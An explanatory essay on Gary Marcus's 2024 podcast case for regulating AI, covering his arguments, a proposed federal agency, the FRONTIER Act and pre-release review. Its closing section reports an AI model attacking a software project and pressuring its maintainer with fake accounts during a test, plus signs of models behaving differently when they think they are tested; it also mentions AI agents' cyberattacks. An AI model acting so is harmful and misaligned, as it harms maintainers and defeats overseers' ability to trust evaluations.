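# Gary Marcus on The Sunday Show: his 2024 case for regulating AI in the United States

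## The interview and its case against the AI companies

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of how the AI industry builds its products. WGBH's *Gary Marcus* page lists him as an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and the founder of two AI companies, one of which Uber bought. In 2023 he testified before the US Senate beside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. MIT Press published his book *Taming Silicon Valley* on 17 September 2024. *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview with him about the book, came out five days later on The Sunday Show, the podcast of Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet that Justin Hendrix edits. The interview was mainly about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code from patterns learned in large bodies of data.

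Hendrix first asked about a chapter on the "moral descent of Silicon Valley", and Marcus recalled Larry Page, the Google founder, who he thinks sincerely believed in the motto "Don't Be Evil". Marcus had loved gadgets since his first Commodore 64, but he said his view of the industry soured after ChatGPT became unexpectedly popular in November 2022. They then discussed the harms of generative AI, the companies' warnings of catastrophe, the limits of the technology and OpenAI's drift from its nonprofit charter. They turned last to remedies, including a federal agency for AI, testing before release and a consumer boycott. When Hendrix remarked that Marcus seemed to be hedging about his chances, Marcus said he was not "super optimistic" and had not written the book assuming he would win.

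He recalled having "11 or something like that" proposals. The publisher's description, on Leigh Bureau's *Taming Silicon Valley* page, counts eight, and the gap is probably a matter of grouping. The part of the book that sets out his demands has eleven chapters before its summing-up:

- data rights
- privacy
- transparency, meaning a duty to disclose facts about a system, such as its training data and test results
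- liability, meaning a legal duty to pay for, or otherwise answer for, harm one has caused
- public education about AI
- independent oversight
- oversight in several layers
- incentives for good AI
- an AI agency
- international governance
- research into trustworthy AI

### Costs that fall on other people

A negative externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people other than those who profit from it. Marcus used the textbook case, a factory that dumps its chemicals in the water and leaves society to deal with them. His argument about AI companies has the same shape:

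1. The companies gain from generative AI.
2. Its use imposes costs on people who have no share in the gain.
3. The companies do not pay those costs and will not start of their own accord.
4. So government has to make them pay, or prevent the harm.

Marcus also insisted that OpenAI had never made a profit, and in November 2026 he was still writing in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that profits "remain elusive" across the industry (Marcus, 2026). This doesn't weaken the argument, because a company can harm others while losing money. It can also "gain" without making a profit, and Marcus thought that promises alone had already brought the companies high valuations and political influence.

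Marcus gave a long list of harms. Image generators reproduce other people's characters without being asked to. Teenagers use "nudify" software to make fake nude pictures of girls they know. Criminals clone a person's voice and pretend to have kidnapped them. Employers use AI to judge job applications, and a system trained on past hiring may mark down a ballet dancer who wants to be a programmer, because few dancers became programmers in the past.

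Of these cases, the use of artists' work as training data best fits the factory comparison, because the companies do it themselves and, according to Marcus, pay for little of it. In voice-cloning crimes, the criminal does the harm, often with another firm's tool (Marcus himself spoke of "related tools"), so it is less obvious who should pay. Marcus inferred discrimination in hiring from what is known about such systems. He called it "almost certain" and complained that no law let anyone audit the systems to find out.

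In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) added to his list of harms a wave of computer break-ins that October and the use of generative AI for surveillance, while granting that the effects on jobs had been milder than some people expected. Judging whether the harms outweigh the benefits would take figures for both, which the list doesn't provide. But the externality argument depends only on there being real harms that fall on people other than the companies causing them.

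Marcus said the companies would not pay voluntarily because they make more money if they ignore the problem and because they do not know how to fix it. Nobody, he said, can look inside these systems and see why they produce what they produce. He called it "a fig leaf, not a solution" when a company worth trillions gives a million dollars to fight disinformation.

His main evidence that money had changed behaviour was Microsoft's handling of two chatbots. Tay, released in 2016, learned from its users, who soon had it spouting Nazi slogans. Microsoft took it down, within 12 hours by Marcus's account. By 2023 Microsoft had a stake in OpenAI and a new chatbot, Sydney, that ran on OpenAI's technology. Sydney told Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, that it was in love with him and that he should get a divorce. This time Microsoft patched the product and carried on, while its chief executive,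 Satya Nadella, talked of making Google dance.

Two cases are thin evidence, and they differ in more than the money at stake. Tay produced its slogans in public, whereas Sydney's declaration appeared in one reporter's chat, so a patch was a more sensible response to Sydney than it would have been to Tay. Still, Nadella's remark suggests that competition determined how fast Microsoft moved, which is most of what Marcus needs to show.

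Marcus's reviewers objected to the step from unpaid costs to government action. An externality shows that something is wrong with the incentives, but it doesn't determine the remedy. Michael Rosen, a lawyer at the American Enterprise Institute, argues in *AI in the Crosshairs* that industry associations can write independent, enforceable guidelines and would serve developers and users far better than national or international bodies. Jewell, in *Book Commentary*, objects that Marcus's rules would in practice further disenfranchise ordinary people. The problem with Rosen's alternative is that the associations' members would be the same firms that, on Marcus's account, leave the costs to others. Marcus had not softened his position on self-regulation by September 2026, when PBS News ran a television interview with him under the headline *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus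 says*.

### Is talk of catastrophe a distraction?

Hendrix suggested that the companies would probably say they take these problems seriously, fund work on them and go to Capitol Hill. Marcus replied that executives prefer to talk about machines taking over the world. He did not rule out such scenarios and was glad that somebody studies them. But he argued that because nobody can measure them and they have no consequences today, they draw attention away from harms that the companies cannot fix.

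Marcus suggested that the "worst culprit" might be Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He paraphrased Amodei as saying that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) might kill everyone within three years, but said that Amodei "has done nothing to slow down the race".

Marcus argued that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from deepfakes and biased hiring. He also hinted that Amodei might not be sincere, since someone who believed AI could cause a catastrophe would slow down, but said he did not know what Amodei really believes.

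Amodei has since slowed down a little. He disclosed in an essay that Anthropic had put off training its next model, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, so that Anthropic could improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits what people intend) and guard it better against theft, according to the passage posted on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted the delay. In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on speed.

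Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think it matters less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the direction but says it does not go far enough, and in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One commenter on LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had merely reached a natural gap between training runs. The delay does not make Marcus wrong about 2024, when there was none, but it does make the hint of insincerity harder to repeat, because the hint rested on Amodei doing nothing.

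A different suspicion has gained ground since the interview. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the two companies seemed to be courting public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but asks why the industry should police itself. This objection is stronger than Marcus's because it holds whatever Amodei believes.

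Marcus's views have also shifted since 2024. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligent AI. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed the bill, partly because he thought it neglected current risks in favor of hypothetical ones, but he allowed that a temporary pause might be necessary, "maybe even one that lasts for a number of years". Six days later, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) quoted an Anthropic employee who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He thought some of this might be marketing, but he treated it as an admission and a reason to act, whereas in 2024 he had seen such talk mainly as a diversion.

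He still doesn't expect extinction, because humans are too widespread and resilient. He fears lesser catastrophes, such as pathogens designed with AI, wars started by AI-made disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure. "My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high", he wrote, using the field's shorthand for the probability of disaster. He thinks the danger comes from machines that are too unreliable for the power people are giving them, rather than from machines that are too clever. On that view, biased hiring and a wrecked power grid have the same cause, which largely removes the contrast he drew in the interview between present harms and catastrophe.

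### The river-crossing puzzle

Marcus was making the claim about unreliability long before the book. He wrote his dissertation, under the psychologist Steven Pinker, on how children learn the English past tense and how they learn differently from neural networks, the forerunners of today's chatbots. He says that in 2001 he predicted hallucination, in which an AI system presents a false statement as fact.

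To explain the problem, Marcus borrowed a distinction from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 1 is quick, automatic thinking, such as finishing a familiar phrase. System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking, such as working through a proof. Marcus said current AI is good at System 1 but fails when a task requires System 2.

Marcus's favourite demonstration was a children's puzzle in which some people must get a goat and a cabbage across a river by boat without leaving the two alone together. Versions of it are all over the internet, so they are in the training data, and chatbots solve them. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter sent Marcus a version without the goat and cabbage, in which a man and a woman with a boat simply want to cross. In the chatbot's solution, the man rowed over, left the boat, swam back, somehow recovered the boat and then fetched the woman. Marcus's ten-year-old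 daughter said to put them both in the boat. Publishers Weekly's review of *Taming Silicon Valley* cites an example of the same kind from the book. ChatGPT's answer was that one kilogram of bricks weighs the same as two kilograms of feathers, which would be correct for the well-known riddle, where the weights are equal.

Marcus concluded from failures like these that the system had matched a pattern rather than reasoned, and that more data would add patterns without adding reasoning. He therefore thought it was a bad bet to rely on the scaling hypothesis, the view that more data and computing power are enough to make present methods generally intelligent. He wanted neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks that learn well from data with explicit symbols and rules that support reasoning. He argued that such a system could check its own assertions. Galactica, a chatbot that Meta released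 shortly before ChatGPT, had written that Elon Musk was in a fatal car crash in March 2018. In Marcus's view, a system able to weigh evidence would have caught the error, because Musk has been in the news every day since.

The doubtful step in Marcus's argument is from the failure of one system to the claim that its method will go on failing. He had some support for that claim in September 2024, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 two years earlier and he had seen no significant progress since on reasoning or hallucination. He was willing to bet that within five years people would look back on scaling and ask, "What were they thinking?"

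Less than halfway through those five years, the part about reasoning looks wrong. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He made the proof with Claude, whose training data contained no solution. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

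Marcus (2026) responded within two days in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calling the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but arguing that people were misreading it. An exceptional mathematician had guided the work for months, and the AI could not have done it alone. The work also relied on Lean, which is symbolic software, and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built up over years. Medicine and business, he argued, have nothing comparable and no easy way to verify an answer. He compared the proof to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which did not generalise to much else. He also found the 250,000-page proof inelegant.

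The complaint about length lasted a few days. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Alpöge admitted his page count was a joke and that the true figure was about 60,000. By 26 November, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Lean code to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The point about human guidance is fair for this proof, but OpenAI's single-prompt results are evidence against it as a general limit.

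Lean is the more interesting part of his reply, because a neural network working with symbolic software is roughly what he had been asking for. But Lean is mainly a checker. It can reject a false step, but it doesn't come up with the strategy of a proof. A neural network and a mathematician did that, and in 2024 Marcus had said that such networks were "not even close" to the reasoning of a ten-year-old. He was right that a symbolic checker would be valuable, but he underestimated how far the networks could go. It is unclear whether scale alone got them there, because developers have changed their training methods as well as the size of their models since GPT-4.

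Most subjects have no equivalent of Lean, and his complaint holds up better in those. The testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's late-October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra also came second among all models for the number of facts it got right, so a model can evidently know a lot and still guess often.

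The low figures are also awkward for Marcus, who told Hendrix that "nobody actually has a solution" to hallucination. One of Google's language models guessed on only 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. A model can lower this rate by declining to answer more often, so a low rate doesn't make it accurate. But declining is much better than inventing a car crash, and the range of rates suggests that developers have a good deal of control over the problem.

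Marcus's emphasis has shifted along with the technology. In the interview, he complained that a chatbot had said he owned a pet chicken called Henrietta, and that chatbots could not run a web search to check such claims. In his boycott essay, he complained that people had given chatbots access to the internet. He now wants developers to either make language models reliable or go back to "square one" and build systems that behave the same way every time.

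### Policy as a route to better AI

Asked by Hendrix, Marcus said he wanted rules both to limit harm and to push the science in a better direction. He said he had never seen such an "intellectual monoculture". He estimated that some $50 billion had gone into scaling in two years, and said this money had drawn in the talent and left other approaches unable to compete. He compared the situation to the 1920s, when biologists assumed that genes were made of protein and spent years looking for the right protein.

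Marcus proposed three remedies. Government should pay for research into other kinds of AI, as it has for medicine and aeronautics. Tax incentives should reward "pro-social" AI. Consumers should refuse to use generative AI until the companies pay artists and deal with discrimination and hallucination. He thought the effect would be amazing if everybody refused for six months. In an interview with The Deep View, a newsletter, he called it a "lie" that regulation and innovation are opposed, and pointed to seat belts, aviation and drugs.

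The comparison with seat belts shows that rules and progress can go together, but engineers already knew how to make seat belts when governments required them. Nobody has yet built the trustworthy neurosymbolic system that Marcus has in mind, so a law cannot just demand it. Research is therefore the most convincing of the three proposals. The biology example supports it, because a fair chance that the favourite is wrong is reason enough to fund rivals. The mathematics of 2026 has lowered that chance but not removed it. The tax proposal is hard to judge because Marcus did not tell Hendrix who would decide what counts as pro-social.

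The boycott conflicts with his own argument about externalities. People would refuse to fly in planes that kept crashing, as he said, because passengers die in crashes, but most victims of voice-cloning scams are not the people who enjoy the chatbot. A user who gives it up bears all the inconvenience and gets almost none of the benefit, which is the usual reason for leaving externalities to government. Marcus recognized this and argued instead that there is a "moral cost" to using the products. He also conceded that he was unlikely to persuade enough people to join. By September 2026 he had lost faith in the government and was calling the boycott a last resort.

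Much of Marcus's programme would still stand if he were wrong about the technology. The research proposal, any tax incentives meant to steer design, and the demand that consumers hold out for a chatbot that doesn't hallucinate depend most on that claim. The proposals on data rights, privacy, transparency, liability, oversight and the agency depend only on the harms. An illustrator's claim to be paid for her work is the same whether or not the model trained on it can work out how to get two people across a river. Fraud may even get worse as the systems improve, since mistakes such as getting the name of the victim's bank wrong don't help a swindler. Marcus, however, told Hendrix that generative AI lends itself to phishing because it is so bad at getting facts right.

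## A federal AI agency

Of all the proposals in the book, Marcus said that creating an AI agency was the "single best thing" Congress could do. He wanted the agency to last, have real powers and be nimble enough to keep up with the technology. He told Hendrix that Congress would not create it any time soon, and that other countries would probably create their own first.

Marcus's agency would do more than existing bodies that sound similar, because it could also enforce rules against companies. The White House's Task Force for Super Intelligence is a coordinating office, which gets government departments to work together. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, two senators press the task force's chair, the director of national intelligence, for a comprehensive approach to AI safety. The federal testing centre, the Center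 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examines AI systems and helps to write standards. A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish it permanently in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Hendrix also brought up Mark MacCarthy, a Georgetown scholar who favours a single regulator for the digital industries. Because it would cover more than AI, such a regulator could help with deepfakes, which are often made with one company's software and spread on another's site. Marcus answered only about AI.

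### The 2023 hearing

Marcus had made the same proposal sixteen months earlier, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. The Senate Judiciary Committee published the official record as *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Richard Durbin, who then chaired the full committee, said that Congress had a humbling record on fast-moving technology and that the Senate existed to "slow things down". He asked Marcus which agency could meet the challenge. Marcus named the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices fraud and unfair competition, and the Federal Communications Commission, but thought the country probably needed a "Cabinet-level organization" because the risks were numerous, there was much to keep up with, and somebody had to coordinate the work. He admitted that this did not fully solve the problem of a changing world.

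In the interview, Marcus recalled Durbin saying that the Senate was too slow to make policy for each new technology, though he added that he was putting words in Durbin's mouth. Marcus had the gist right, since Durbin had doubted that Congress could respond quickly or with enough expertise, and had said he hoped it would create "a great U.S. agency".

Senator Lindsey Graham then asked the three witnesses whether they wanted an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress". Altman said he would be enthusiastic and Marcus said "Absolutely". Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, did not think a new agency was necessary. When Senator John Kennedy demanded specifics, Marcus asked for a safety review before release, like the one for drugs, and a "nimble monitoring agency" that would watch products after release and could recall them. A month later, Marcus (2023) added in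 *Replies to Senate Queries* that the companies should pay for inspections and that the rules needed enforcement.

### Why one agency?

Put together from the hearing and the interview, the argument goes like this:

1. AI changes faster than Congress can legislate.
2. Judging AI systems takes expertise that members of Congress lack.
3. Existing agencies give AI only part of their attention, and existing law has gaps.
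4. So one expert body, with powers of its own, should work on AI full time.

Marcus illustrated the speed problem by saying that senators can't pass a new law whenever GPT-6 turns out to differ from GPT-5. But many laws don't need to mention a model, just as a law against fraud applies whatever tool the swindler uses. Agencies can be slow too, and Montgomery warned the senators against delaying action on risks that regulators could already address.

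Speed matters more for technical details. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill. If developers learn to get the same abilities with less computing, this threshold will miss models that ought to be covered, and someone needs the power to change it without waiting for another act of Congress. Marcus's point about speed is therefore a good reason to let an agency set thresholds and tests, but a weaker reason to let it decide developers' basic duties.

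Marcus used the weight-loss drug Wegovy to argue for an agency with expertise in AI. Senators don't study the charts themselves to decide whether the drug is safe. They leave that to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose staff understand medicine and can bring in outsiders. He wanted a similar agency for AI, partly to stop "hucksters" from selling educational software that doesn't work, and partly so that the country would notice if somebody invented an effective product.

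Senators would need experts to evaluate AI models, and AI companies want to hire the same people. When Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run a federal AI agency, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send the senators recommendations. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act. It would have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale and raised its budget from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Trahan's office. But higher pay would help any government body that works on AI, so this doesn't show that a new one is needed either.

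The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. Marcus described the present arrangement as "muddling through". He praised Lina Khan, who then led the FTC, for using its existing powers against fraud. But he didn't believe that "10 people in 10 different agencies" paying a little attention to AI could handle it.

Montgomery argued at the hearing that rules should depend on how people use AI, because the risk does. Existing regulators had said they could act in their own fields. Her position makes good sense for some of Marcus's own examples. An official who already deals with hiring discrimination is better placed to judge a biased hiring tool than a newcomer who knows about neural networks.

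Two senators found weaknesses in it. Chris Coons said the existing regulators lacked resources and many of the legal powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed. Mazie Hirono pointed out that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, which makes it hard to regulate by use. Congress could answer Coons by giving the existing agencies more money and power. Hirono's objection is harder to answer that way, because a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any one agency's field. That seems to me the best argument for a new agency, but it supports a narrower one than Marcus wanted, responsible for the models rather than for everything people do with them.

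A new agency would not by itself close the gaps in existing law. Marcus's example was defamation, which usually depends on what the speaker intended, and a chatbot has no intentions. Congress or the courts would have to decide who is liable for a chatbot's false accusation, or Congress would have to give the agency power to decide.

Marcus conceded that a new agency would intrude on the responsibilities of many existing ones and take a lot of work to set up. He mentioned the Department of Homeland Security, whose creation "a lot of people didn't enjoy". He wanted companies to pay for inspections, which would cover part of the cost but also make the agency depend on the industry for money.

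### Whom would it serve?

Senator Josh Hawley raised the best-known objection at the 2023 hearing. He warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is meant to supervise, and preferred to let people sue AI companies. Altman's offer to recommend staff shows how capture might begin without bad faith. The industry employs many of the people who understand the technology, so a regulator will tend to hire from the industry and ask it for advice.

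Marcus's best reply is in his opening statement that day. He wanted independent scientists to work closely with government, have access to systems before their release, and "hold the companies' feet to the fire". The agency could then get advice from people outside the companies. The risk would remain, since scientists may also hope for jobs or grants from the companies, but existing regulators face it too.

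Michael Rosen, who would leave the rules to industry associations, makes the related complaint that the AI giants mostly want regulation because it would protect them from smaller competitors. The worry about small companies is reasonable, because a large company can afford a compliance department and a start-up often can't. But a law can exempt start-ups, and an association has little power over a company that refuses to join.

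Jeremy Ray Jewell responds to the book by arguing that intellectual-property law has long served the few and powerful, and that ordinary people have made up for it with piracy, free media and open-source software. He thinks Marcus is asking the public to support rules that would again protect the powerful. He also thinks most people care little about how AI works, and notes that the subject seldom came up in the 2024 presidential campaign.

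Jewell's argument applies mainly to copyright, and he says little about how a federal agency would do the damage. He does give reason to worry about whose complaints an agency would hear, since a record label can send lawyers to Washington, unlike a teenager targeted by a deepfake. But the teenager would have no more influence over the companies without an agency, and Jewell doesn't offer her an alternative.

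### Independence from the president

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) has since proposed a more detailed design in *The AI Regulatory Commission*. His commission would have perhaps five members and could investigate companies, demand reports, make rules, impose fines, and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Courts could review its rules and fines. Sunstein leaves open whether it should license AI companies or take its funding from them.

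Sunstein would like the commission to be independent, to reduce political pressure, but he thinks Congress probably no longer has the power to make it so because of *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided six to three on 29 June 2026. President Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic members over policy disagreements, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, as the law firm Sidley explains in *The End of the Independent Agency*. The Court sided with Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such commissioners. Congress can no longer protect members of a commission that exercises executive power from being fired at will, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. In the Federal Reserve's case, the Court did not allow Trump to fire a director,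 according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise to dismiss members of the AI commission only for good cause, though he says nobody could enforce the promise.

The ruling weakens Marcus's proposal less than Sunstein's. A Cabinet-level organization answers to the president anyway, and so does the FDA, which Marcus took as his model. But the ruling does weaken the hope that the agency would last. A president who dislikes its decisions can replace the people who make them, and the next president can do the same. The ruling is not a reason to rely on the FTC instead, because the FTC now has the same weakness.

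### The FRONTIER Act and the states

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the bipartisan bill closest to Marcus's proposed agency. It would create an under secretary for AI security. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, would have to publish reports on their models' abilities and risks and tell the under secretary about critical safety incidents. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office. The under secretary would also license outside organizations to check the developers' work. At the 2023 hearing, Graham and Altman wanted the government to license the developers themselves.

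The bill partly addresses Rosen's worry about small companies, because a developer's duties grow with its size. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that it applies only to "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models.

The fiercest dispute is over state laws. The June draft would have overridden state rules on the development of AI models for three years while leaving states free to regulate their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, a kind of transparency Marcus wants. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling",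 quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill narrowed the override to three specific functions. Americans for Responsible Innovation was still not satisfied, and in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* it also complains that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations.

The sponsors say one national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Marcus made a similar argument in 2023, when he told Durbin that companies might have to train separate, expensive models if Missouri and California had different requirements. Whether replacing state rules with a national standard is worthwhile depends on how strict the federal rules would be and whether anyone would enforce them.

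In September 2026 Trahan, Obernolte and eight other members of the House urged its leaders to act immediately on AI, after OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their letter, which Trahan's office describes in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), asked for votes on AI bills that already had bipartisan support. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee at the time.

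Even if the bill passes, Marcus would get only part of what he asked for, because it deals mainly with catastrophic risk from the largest developers. The states and existing agencies would still handle biased hiring tools, nudify software and cloned voices, which made up much of his case in the interview.

### An agency instead of a ban

Marcus repeated his call for an agency in a September 2026 post opposing the Sanders-Casar bill. He objected that the bill neglected current risks, and that a permanent, US-only ban on research into superhuman AI was too broad and would guarantee that the country fell behind. He also thought the bill was naive about how hard it is to measure an AI system's abilities, and that this would leave authoritarians room to manipulate the rules.

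Marcus preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk. It would let developers build more capable and autonomous systems only after showing "a capable independent authority" with high assurance that people could keep them under control. Developers could still build narrow tools and systems well below the frontier without doing this. Marcus liked this wording because it gives companies a standard to meet, whereas lifting the ban would take another act of Congress.

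If no company could meet the standard, the effect would be much like a ban until one did. Unlike a ban, though, the standard would let officials approve a system once the evidence was good enough. They could also approve one too early, under pressure from a company or from a president with the power to dismiss them. An agency can be independent of the companies, but after *Slaughter* it is hard to see how Congress could make this one independent of the White House.

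## Testing and review before release

Marcus told Hendrix that he wished he had one demand instead of eleven, because one would be easier to discuss on podcasts. One possibility he suggested was requiring developers to test a system's potential benefits and harms before releasing it widely.

Read literally, this would let a company test its own product and keep the results to itself. Marcus evidently wants more. At the 2023 hearing he asked for a safety review like the one for drugs, where the FDA has the last word and not the manufacturer. That is pre-deployment review, an outside examination of an AI system's risks and benefits before its wide release. The argument for it goes roughly like this:

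1. Once millions of people use a model, much of the harm it does is hard to undo.
2. Some of that harm will show up if somebody examines the model first.
3. The developer has money riding on the release, so it may not look very hard, or may go ahead whatever it finds.
4. So somebody without that interest should examine the model first and have a say in whether it comes out.

Microsoft's haste in releasing Sydney supports Marcus's point about money. It is less certain that a review before release would find the harm. "A say" could also mean anything from nonbinding advice to a veto.

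### One model, four kinds of review

Suppose a company plans to launch a frontier model called Heron in a month. Heron is very good at writing code, and with some coaxing it will also help a stranger break into a hospital's computers.

If the company relies on its own tests, its staff may miss this flaw, and outsiders learn only what the company tells them. If the staff find it, executives decide whether to fix Heron, delay it, or launch on time and hope the flaw causes no harm.

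With voluntary access, the company lets government experts try Heron before the launch. They may know more than the company about attacks on hospitals, and may find problems its staff missed. But they can only advise, and if the company dislikes their advice, it doesn't have to invite them again.

If outside testing is compulsory, the company can't refuse it. The examiners look for flaws and report what they find. If the law requires nothing more, the company can still launch Heron despite a warning, but having that warning on file would look bad if the hospital later sued.

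Under an approval rule, the company cannot legally launch Heron until a regulator agrees. If the tests are inconclusive, Heron stays in the laboratory until the company produces better evidence, whereas without the rule it would go on sale.

### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

Drug companies have carried that burden of proof for decades, and Congress imposed it after people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, recounts the history. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a new liquid form of a drug for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical found in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, though the FDA had only 60 days to reject one. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide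 had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress gave the agency 180 days and required trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

Requiring approval before release is attractive for AI because a developer knows far more about its model than the government does. If the developer can't sell the model until it has persuaded a regulator, it has a strong reason to share what it knows.

But a drug has a specific purpose. Wegovy is for losing weight, so a trial can compare people who take it with people who don't, and officials can set the weight lost against the side effects. Heron has no single benefit to weigh, because its users will have it write wedding speeches, tax software and, in a few cases, malware. Marcus's example of educational software that doesn't work is much easier to test, because a school can measure whether children learn more with it. A drug-style trial therefore suits a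 product sold for one job better than the general model underneath. Examiners of the general model have to list particular dangers and test for each, and they will miss any they didn't think to list.

Wegovy's molecule also stays the same after approval, whereas a developer may change its model every few weeks, sometimes to repair a fault. Reviewing every change would delay repairs, but without any new reviews, the version on sale would soon differ from the one officials approved. A sensible rule would require new tests only when a change might affect safety, but someone would have to decide which changes qualify, and the developer will know about each change first.

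A patient who takes a drug usually bears most of the risk and gets most of the benefit, but much of the harm on Marcus's list falls on people who never use the product. A trial that followed only Heron's customers could miss that harm, because all of them might be satisfied, including the one who broke into the hospital. This strengthens the case for review, since careful customers can't protect everybody else, but it also makes review harder, because examiners have to guess what strangers with bad intentions will try.

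*Certified Safe* instead bases its proposal on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new type of plane. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than some large amount of computing. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for that model, and the developer would plan experiments to show that it met each one. Release would depend on the results. Because each model gets its own list, the regulator doesn't need a single definition of a safe model, which solves part of the problem about purpose.

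The paper's evidence that this works is that American commercial aviation had recorded two deaths since 2010, with over ten million flights a year. That figure slightly overstates the FAA's success because it leaves out two crashes abroad of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. Those crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Aviation has also had a century of crashes to learn from, and engineers mostly understand why a wing breaks, whereas Marcus complains that nobody can see why chatbots produce what they do.

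Review may still be possible despite that ignorance. Doctors have used many drugs without knowing how they worked, because trials showed that the drugs were effective. But a trial is useful only if the product behaves the same way afterwards.

### Can a test tell a safe model from a dangerous one?

Unlike a pill, an AI model may work differently inside a trial than outside it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less, but also that their output more often included statements that they were being tested.

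Anthropic may have trained the newer models to behave better, or the models may have behaved well because they thought the scenario was a test, and would otherwise attack more often. The two findings fit either explanation, and an official deciding whether to approve one of these models would badly need to know which was right.

The same episode supports the case for outside testing, because the examiners saw Mythos 5 do something that would be unacceptable in a released product. Asking the model would not have been enough, because when the institute separately asked it about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful.

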